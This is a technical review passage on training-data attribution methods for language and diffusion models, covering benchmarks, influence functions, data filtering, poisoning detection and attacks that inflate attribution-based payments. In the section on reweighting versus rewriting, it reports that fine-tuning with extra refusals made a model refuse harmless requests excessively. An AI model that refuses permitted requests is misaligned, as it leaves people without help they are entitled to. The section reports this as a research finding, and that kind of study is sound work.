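In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared influence methods on choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. For fact tracing, they replaced names in the supporting documents, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that shared words would help less.

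The next table compares gradient similarity with BM25, with similarity between the model's internal activations (its representations), and with classifiers trained for each task. The first row gives a one-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks after training on the selected text. The unsafe-example rows give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The last row gives the share of supporting documents among the top 50. The last three rows use an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

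| Task | BM25 | Representation similarity | Gradient similarity | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining text | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| Finding unsafe examples | not tested | 0.989 | 0.567 | 0.827 |
| The same, with safe refusals added | not tested | 0.585 | 0.442 | 0.817 |
| Tracing altered facts | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 | not tested |

No method was best on every task. Randomly chosen pretraining text scored 49.8%, so no method beat it by a full point. Gradient similarity needed 11 times as much computation as random selection, while the classifier that looks for educational text needed 1.07 times as much. When Jiao and colleagues chose instructions for fine-tuning, gradient similarity did worse than random selection on all three target tests.

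The results for unsafe examples depended on what else was in the data. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then added safe examples in which an assistant refuses a toxic request. Influence methods and representation similarity often flagged these refusals as unsafe because they resembled the unsafe examples in style. The safety classifier Wildguard was almost unaffected.

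Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods beat simpler baselines at tracing altered facts. Their results support this for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, where the best attribution method found 50% of the supporting documents and representation similarity found 38%. On the larger model, the two approaches tied, and an unscaled gradient dot product found only 23%, fewer than BM25.

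### Curvature in diffusion models

For image generators, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) adapted K-FAC to the diffusion loss. The main technical choice was which matrix to use in place of the Hessian.

Earlier attribution methods for diffusion models approximated the curvature of the loss with a matrix built from squared loss gradients. The better the network predicts the noise, the more this matrix understates the curvature. Suppose a network has one parameter and one output, f, which changes linearly with the parameter at a slope of 1. If the true noise is ε, the loss is (ε − f)² and its curvature is 2. The Gauss-Newton matrix gives exactly 2, while the squared gradient is 4(ε − f)², which is only 0.04 when the prediction is off by 0.1.

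Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that their version outperformed earlier methods on the linear datamodeling score and in tests where they removed the top-ranked images and retrained the model. It also needed no method-specific tuning. However, it predicts changes in proxies such as the diffusion loss, and a small change in the loss on an image doesn't necessarily mean a small change in what the model generates.

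### Measuring a change in the generated image

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, measure something closer to the drawing process. At each step, a diffusion model's output determines how to change a noisy image. Their method, TID, adds noise to the generated image and estimates how differently the network would respond if it had never seen a given training example:

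score(i, q) ≈ average over noise draws of (g_qᵀG⁻¹gᵢ)².

Here g_q and gᵢ are gradients of the network's summed output on noisy versions of the query and the training image, and G is the curvature matrix, which TID approximates with K-FAC. Because of the square, scores are never negative, so TID can be used to find training images that affected a generated image, but it can't be used to determine whether they made that image more or less likely.

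To test it, Liu and colleagues took a set of generated images, removed the 2% of training images ranked highest for each one, retrained the model, and generated the images again from the same starting noise. Diffusion models are unusually stable under this kind of retraining, so removing random training images leaves the new pictures almost identical to the old ones. The score is the chance that a picture changes more after targeted removal than after random removal, averaged over four measures of image similarity, so 0.5 is no better than random.

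| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in CLIP features | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DAS, an earlier gradient method | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS, which unlearns each query | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Much of TID's accuracy came from measuring the network's output instead of the usual denoising loss. Switching to that loss lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 0.835 to 0.757, and using different random noise for the query and the training images lowered it to 0.758. Changing the curvature matrix to Mlodozeniec and colleagues' kind lowered it only to 0.792. This doesn't contradict their argument about squared loss gradients, because TID's matrix uses gradients of the output, which don't shrink as the predictions improve. Adding the leverage correction barely changed the score.

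TID still has to repeat work on the training images for every query. TIDE avoids this through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a slower one. The small model takes the diffusion network's internal activations as input and turns each image into 768 numbers. It is trained to rank the other images in a batch in the same order as TID does. The analyst then stores the numbers for all training images, and each query needs only a few forward passes and a similarity search.

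Once those numbers are stored, a query takes milliseconds, which is less time than generating the image and four to five orders of magnitude less than TID takes. The upfront work includes training the small model, which works for only one diffusion model and dataset. TIDE's reliability also depends on the rankings it was trained to reproduce, although on these datasets its accuracy in retraining tests stayed close to TID's.

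### Tracing a concept instead of an output

A single output can poorly represent the behaviour an analyst wants to explain. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice, along with remarks about identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training texts about legal terms and tax relief.

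Kowal and colleagues instead choose a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as an "evil" persona. They replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of v·a(q), where a(q) is the vector of activations at one layer when the model reads the query q. The rest of the influence function stays the same. For the revenge answer, this method retrieved training examples about criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories.

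Changing the target doesn't make the calculation cheaper. Scoring 1,000 training examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, and neither figure includes the upfront work on the Hessian. The savings come from dropping parts of the formula:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, and ignore how the parameters connect the query's activations to the training example's. What remains is the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.
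2. Approximate that gradient by the difference between the activations for the training response and for the response the model would have given. This version, called projection difference, took 142 seconds.
3. Leave out the model's own response and take the dot product of v with the training example's activations. This version, called the vector filter, took 57 seconds.

The last version measures how strongly an example expresses the concept, even if the model already behaved that way, so it no longer estimates the effect of training.

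Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on four narrow fine-tuning datasets, such as one of bad medical advice, that make a model broadly malicious. They removed high-scoring examples and retrained. The full Concept Influence method did best on all four datasets. The shortcuts were competitive when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but became unreliable when the harmful data consisted of mistakes in school mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Concept Influence also requires a good direction for the concept, so it doesn't suit investigations where the behaviour is still unknown.

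### What retraining can check

Retraining large generators to check influence estimates takes too much computation. Chang and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model was trained on two passes through its 160 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1.5 × 10²² operations, or six months on one processor running at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The hundred models needed for a linear datamodeling score would take nearly 50 years of processor time. A large company could manage that, but a model ten times the size, trained on a hundred times as much text, would need a thousand times as much computation.

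Random subsets are also a weak test for widely repeated facts, because they almost never leave out every document that states the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately removing the relevant sentences. Their whole project, including failed runs, used 1,730 hours of processor time.

The tail-patch test requires less computation, but it measures the effect of training on an example again. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compared it with retraining, using a small language model trained on two million tokens of literature. Such open-ended text has no single correct source, since a sentence can take its facts, style and structure from different places.

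DABGO, the attribution method of Berdoz and colleagues, measures how training on the generated text affects the model's loss on training examples, rather than the reverse. It trains one copy of the model to make the generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then finds the training examples whose loss differs most between the copies. The influence-function formula g_qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ gives the same result if the query and the training example swap places, which is a reason to expect this to work. When Berdoz and colleagues removed DABGO's top examples and retrained, the loss on the generated text rose more than with three other methods, in line with the tail-patch results, but they checked only four generated texts.

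The ranking of methods can also change between models. In Chang and colleagues' tail-patch tests on the eight-billion-parameter model, TrackStar identified influential examples better than BM25 did. On Berdoz and colleagues' small Wikipedia model, one training step on BM25's top example changed the likelihood of the generated text by 159% on average, compared with 4% for TrackStar's. Besides using a smaller model, Berdoz and colleagues left out TrackStar's correction for features that the queries share, used generated sentences instead of short factual answers, and counted decreases in likelihood as well as increases.

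Researchers can use a small model that they can retrain to find faults in an influence method, such as the loss of confident tokens in cross-entropy gradients, because the same formula applies at any size. Small models are less useful for predicting which documents influence a large model. For the shutdown query, the most influential texts shared words with the query at 810 million parameters and a theme with it at 52 billion. Validating a method on the smaller model would therefore have given little evidence of whether it could detect influence from texts that share only a theme with the query.

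## Choosing a method and acting on its scores

The best influence method depends on the model, the number of queries and what people will do with the scores. The table below updates Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2024 comparison of seven methods and adds six more. An asterisk marks an entry that later evidence has changed. There are n training examples, p parameters, T training steps, C saved checkpoints and K trained models, and a compressed gradient has D numbers.

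| Method | Upfront work | Work per query | Extra storage | Models | Sensitive to hyperparameters | Used on generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deletion | np² + p³ operations | np + p² operations | p² + 2n numbers | Linear regression | No | No |
| BoostIn | Little | n operations per tree | Little | Boosted trees | Not tested | No |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | n forward passes | n log n operations | n lists of features | Nearest neighbours, as a stand-in | Little | No |
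| Leave-one-out retraining | n + 1 trainings | n + 1 forward passes | n + 1 models | Any | No | Yes* |
| Retraining on random subsets | K trainings | K forward passes | K models | Any | No | Yes |
| Data Shapley | Up to 2ⁿ trainings | Up to 2ⁿ forward passes | Up to 2ⁿ models | Any | No | Yes |
| Influence function, solved per query | None | np operations, or many times more* | None | Smooth loss | Yes | Yes* |
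| Influence function, stored gradients | n gradients | 1 gradient, nD operations | nD numbers | Smooth loss | Yes | Yes |
| Representer points | Fine-tuning of the last layer | n dot products | None required | Networks with a linear last layer | No | No |
| TracIn | None | Cnp operations | C models | Trained by gradient descent | Probably* | Yes |
| HyDRA | npT operations | np operations | np numbers, plus checkpoints | Trained by gradient descent | Yes | Related methods* |
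| TRAK | K trainings, Kn gradients | K gradients, KnD operations | KnD numbers | Smooth loss | Yes | Yes |
| MAGIC | None | About T log T training steps | About log T training states | Smooth, repeatable training | Not tested | Yes |

The survey does not list leave-one-out retraining, influence functions or HyDRA as used on generative models. Researchers have since retrained GPT-2 with single sequences missing, applied influence functions to a 52-billion-parameter model, and tested a relative of HyDRA on GPT-2 and Llama. The other two asterisks are there because influence-function solvers can need far more steps than the survey assumes, and because TracIn relies on plain gradient descent.

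### When retraining takes less computation

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that retraining can be faster than influence functions when there are many queries, because the analyst can reuse the retrained models. Suppose training takes ten passes over the data and an analyst trains 1,000 models, each on a random 70% of the examples. This takes 1,000 × 10 × 0.7 = 7,000 passes. An influence function needs no upfront work, but each query takes about two passes, one to solve for the inverse Hessian times the query's gradient and one to compute the training gradients. Retraining therefore takes less computation after about 7,000/2 = 3,500 queries.

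This ignores the 1,000 forward passes that retraining needs for each new query, but with 50,000 training examples, they add less than 1% of the work of one training pass. The number of passes the solver needs matters much more. If it needs ten instead of one, each influence-function query takes 11 passes, and retraining takes less total computation after about 640 queries.

The break-even point also depends on the desired precision. Of the 1,000 models, about 700 are trained on any given example and 300 aren't, so the standard error of the example's effect on the chance of a correct prediction can be as large as 0.035. Halving that error takes 4,000 models, which moves the break-even point to 14,000 queries.

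Storing projected gradients takes one pass over the data, or two if the curvature needs its own, and each later query adds only one gradient and a search. After 3,500 queries, the analyst has made about two passes plus the searches, compared with 7,000 passes for either alternative. Retraining takes more computation however many queries the analyst runs, so the reason to choose it is that it measures the data's effect directly.

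Compression reduces accuracy, however. Li and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 small, using 487 queries. The times below leave out the upfront work.

| Method | Storage | Time for all queries | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing the gradients | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| LoRIF, large | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.343 |
| LoGRA, large | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.312 |
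| LoRIF, small | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 seconds | 0.139 |
| LoGRA, small | 35.9 GiB | 16.4 seconds | 0.137 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds | 0.010 |

LoRIF saves space by compressing each gradient a second time. It can approximate LoGRA's 64-by-64 grid for a layer as one column times one row, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 128. Li and colleagues found that, for the same amount of storage, a rough approximation of a large grid worked better than a more exact copy of a smaller one. On a 70-billion-parameter model, LoRIF's tail-patch score was 0.39 with 1,335 GiB of storage, compared with 0.18 for LoGRA with 1,815 GiB.

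Building the store still requires computing a gradient for every example. According to *Traceprop* (2026), this preparation often takes more computation than the fine-tuning run under study. If fine-tuning makes only one pass over the data, one or two extra passes double or triple the total. Traceprop avoids the extra passes by saving compressed versions of the gradients that training computes anyway. The developer has to set this up before training, and each saved gradient reflects the model at the step when it trained on that example, not the finished model.

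A more efficient implementation also reduces computing time without changing the scores. Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries.

### Finding wrong labels and planted examples

To find mislabelled data, an analyst only needs to rank the training examples, because people will inspect the ones at the top. Sorting by loss is a strong baseline that takes one forward pass per example. On boosted trees, BoostIn did only slightly better.

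Influence scores are most likely to help when a network has memorised a wrong label, because the example's loss is then low and ranking by loss is likely to miss it. A memorised example usually has a large influence on its own prediction, so the analyst can rank examples by this self-influence instead. Brophy and colleagues describe a medical-imaging project that automatically gave less weight to examples with unusual influence scores, which made the models more accurate and reduced the need for expert labelling. But Hammoudeh and Lowd question how much the usual tests, in which researchers corrupt labels themselves, show about real errors or attacks.

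Finding planted examples is a better reason to compute influence, because they must be influential for the attack to work. If the attacker can add only a few, the targeted query should have a few training examples with exceptionally high scores. An analyst who doesn't know the target can search for queries with this pattern. A method that uses only the last layer can miss an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that some attacks were clearly visible in a network's last layer and others only in its first, even with the same architecture and dataset.

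### Explaining one decision

Someone who has been refused a loan may want to know whether the decision depended on a few training records. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite a proposal to treat a decision as unfair if adding or removing a single training example would reverse it. Testing for this requires knowing how much each example affects the model that made the decision, so a ranking of examples or an average over random seeds isn't enough.

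For linear regression, the deletion formula gives the effect of removing an example. For boosted trees or a small network, it is sensible to use a fast method to find perhaps ten candidates, then retrain without them, keeping the seed and data order the same. Removing the candidates one at a time takes ten trainings, and removing them all together takes one more. These runs confirm the effect of the chosen examples, but they can't show that the fast method found all the important ones.

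If the model is too large to retrain, the explanation depends on an estimate with no guarantee of accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd say most such scores offer, at best, guidance on an example's "possible influence". They also criticise the common practice of showing a test image beside its highest-scoring training images. A reader can't tell whether the method overlooked better matches, and tends to see the connection they expect.

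Some models can come with a guarantee that deleting a few training records would not change a decision. Suppose a lender splits its data into 100 separate parts, trains one model on each, and follows the majority vote. If 60 models vote to refuse a loan and 40 to approve it, at least ten votes must change before the refusal loses its majority. Deleting one record affects only one model, so deleting any nine records cannot overturn the refusal. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe guarantees of this kind as coarse upper limits on group influence. The guarantees don't identify which records mattered, and each model in this example learns from only 1% of the data.

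### Selecting training data

Influence scores are of limited use for choosing a small training set. They identify examples whose removal would hurt the model, but a small training set has to be sufficient on its own. Most influence methods give similar scores to similar examples, so taking the highest scores can fill the set with near-duplicates. Hammoudeh and Lowd contrast this with coreset methods, which look for a small set that can replace the full data. These methods often choose one of several equally useful examples and skip the rest.

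The selection also has to save more computation than it uses. In the DATE-LM tests, no method of choosing pretraining text beat random selection by a full percentage point, so a selected subset needs to be compared with a random one of the same size.

### Scoring groups instead of single examples

A developer who plans to discard whole batches of data may not need a score for every example. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) proposes scoring groups directly. With gradient methods, the analyst adds up the gradients in each group and compares the total with the query's gradient. If the score is proportional to the training gradient and the curvature estimate stays the same, the group's score equals the sum of its examples' scores. Grouping saves computation because training software normally computes a batch's combined gradient, and separating the examples takes extra work. Putting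 a million examples into groups of 100 also reduces the number of stored gradients from a million to 10,000.

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* reports that its method sped up influence functions, TracIn and TRAK by up to 10 to 50 times, with some loss of accuracy. The scores remained useful for pruning datasets and finding wrong labels. The experiments covered small and medium-sized problems, and there is still no theoretical analysis of how much accuracy is lost.

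Grouping makes retraining more practical too. With 50,000 examples in 100 groups, leave-one-group-out retraining takes 101 runs instead of 50,001. Each group's score includes interactions among its members, so near-duplicates in the same group can't mask each other's influence. But the score can't show which member mattered, and many helpful examples can hide the effect of a harmful one. Groups therefore work best when their members have something in common, such as a source or an author, and when the developer would keep or remove them together.

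### Whether acting on the scores changes behaviour

Developers often want to use influence scores to change a model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open language models with one to seven billion parameters. Their main target was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world.

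They used EK-FAC to estimate how each fine-tuning example affected the probability of suitable replies to 300 such questions. They then selected the 2.5% of examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 2.5% with the lowest, which should discourage it. For each set, they tried either deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses but not their instructions. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the same data order. They also made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

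Deleting or upweighting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights did not produce a steady trend. Rewriting the responses worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with abstentions, the models abstained more often, and replacing them with direct answers had the opposite effect. Both effects were generally larger and longer-lasting than those of rewriting random examples.

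They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the seven-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. The table shows results for the examples that should most encourage refusal, with those for random examples in brackets. The first two columns measure safe responses to harmful requests. XSTest includes harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Higher scores are better throughout.

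| Change to the training data | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete | 0.784 (0.763) | 0.825 (0.806) | 0.472 (0.600) |
| Double the weight | 0.779 (0.793) | 0.816 (0.853) | 0.536 (0.524) |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 (0.795) | 0.859 (0.844) | 0.252 (0.504) |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 (0.346) | 0.416 (0.631) | 0.252 (0.444) |

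Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly encourage refusal made the model slightly less safe on both tests of harmful requests. Rewriting them as refusals improved safety but halved the XSTest score, which Luo and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal of harmless requests. Deleting random examples changed the XSTest score by 0.084, so small differences in the table may be noise. When examples were rewritten as compliance, choosing them by influence made little difference on WildJailbreak but a large difference on HarmBench.

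The influence formula doesn't predict the effect of rewriting an example, because the new response has a different gradient. The scores still helped locate examples worth changing, although they didn't reliably predict the effect of deleting or upweighting them. Luo and colleagues also selected the examples that most strongly activated the model's internal representation of unanswerable questions. Rewriting these as abstentions had less effect, probably because many already contained one.

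A July 2026 post, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports similar trouble with deletion. It tested several ways of choosing which fine-tuning documents to delete, including classifiers trained on a model's activations and a language model that read each document. When the aim was to change broad behaviours, deleting the chosen documents often worked less well than deleting random ones.

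Filtering has worked better on narrow datasets, such as the bad medical advice in the Concept Influence experiments. This is probably because models learn a broad behaviour from many different examples, so enough remain after a small deletion for them to learn it anyway. A developer who plans to filter data should first run a small test that compares filtering with randomly deleting the same amount of data.

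### Paying contributors

If payments are proportional to influence, the scores must have the right relative sizes as well as the right order. Suppose three contributors have true effects of 1, 2 and 3, and a method scores them 1, 2 and 30. The rank correlation is perfect, but the third contributor would receive 91% of the money instead of 50%. A good linear datamodeling score is therefore not enough to justify a payment scheme.

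Shapley values add up to the model's total performance and are feasible to calculate when there are few contributors. With ten publishers, an exact calculation needs one model for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and more if training is repeated to reduce noise from random seeds. The related Banzhaf value weights every combination equally, rather than every group size as the Shapley value does. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite a proof that Banzhaf rankings are more robust to randomness in training. However, Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total, so a payer would have to rescale them.

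Payments also give contributors a reason to manipulate the scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a developer who collects new data periodically and keeps most of the old data. For each test query, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the 100 highest-scoring training examples and nothing for the rest, because low scores are less reliable. A dishonest contributor makes small changes to genuine images or text before submitting them.

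One attack exploited the tendency of unusual examples to get high influence scores. The contributor changed each example, but not its label, to make the developer's previous model less confident of the correct answer. This required access to the model's predictions but not to its parameters or training data.

| Model and data | Influence method | Share of payments before | Share after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
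| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence function | 0.98% | 6.31% | 6.4 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% | 1.9 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | Data Shapley | 1.12% | 2.18% | 1.9 |
| Small language model, Shakespeare | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% | 2.6 |

The paper's abstract reports inflation of 185% to 643%, but those figures are the new share divided by the old one. The contributor's payments therefore rose to between 1.85 and 6.4 times their original level, an increase of 85% to about 540%. Random image changes of similar size had little effect, so the gains came from choosing the changes carefully. A different attack, which used knowledge of the data distribution instead of the model's predictions, raised payments to between 2.1 and 4.6 times their original level.

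The experiments used small models and don't show how well a developer could detect the altered data. But the attack succeeded against both logistic regression and Data Shapley, so using a simple model or a principled way of sharing credit doesn't prevent it. A developer could check unusually large payments by retraining without that contributor's data. This would catch scores that overstate an example's effect, but not altered data that actually has a large effect.

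### The argument for using only simple models

One response to these difficulties is to use only simple models, such as linear models or small trees, wherever people must be able to trace decisions. People can read the rules of such a model directly. In linear regression, an auditor can also calculate the exact effect of any record and confirm it by refitting in seconds. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that evidence supports this approach in some settings, but say that it becomes harder to justify as the loss of accuracy grows.

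The accuracy lost by choosing a simpler model depends on the task. Brophy and colleagues note that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, so a bank may lose no accuracy by avoiding deep networks. But large boosted ensembles are also too complicated to read, and replacing one with a linear model could cause many more errors. If a boosted model misclassified 8% of 100,000 loan applications and a linear model misclassified 10%, the linear model would make 2,000 more mistakes. For writing text or generating images, no simple model is a realistic substitute for a deep network.

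Simple models are also vulnerable to bad data. A single outlier more than halved the slope of the four-point regression, and four children's records distorted the hospital model in a way its coefficients didn't show. A readable model can therefore be wrong for reasons found only in its training data. Computing influence exactly makes an outlier easier to find, but it helps less with a bias spread across the whole dataset, because no single record contributes much to it.

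Before choosing a model, an organisation can measure how much accuracy it would lose on its own data by using a simple one. If the simple model performs about as well, the ability to check every deletion is a good reason to choose it. If it performs much worse on tabular data, a random forest built for exact deletion is a possible compromise. The forest's predictions are harder to read than a linear model's, but an auditor can still check the effect of a deletion.
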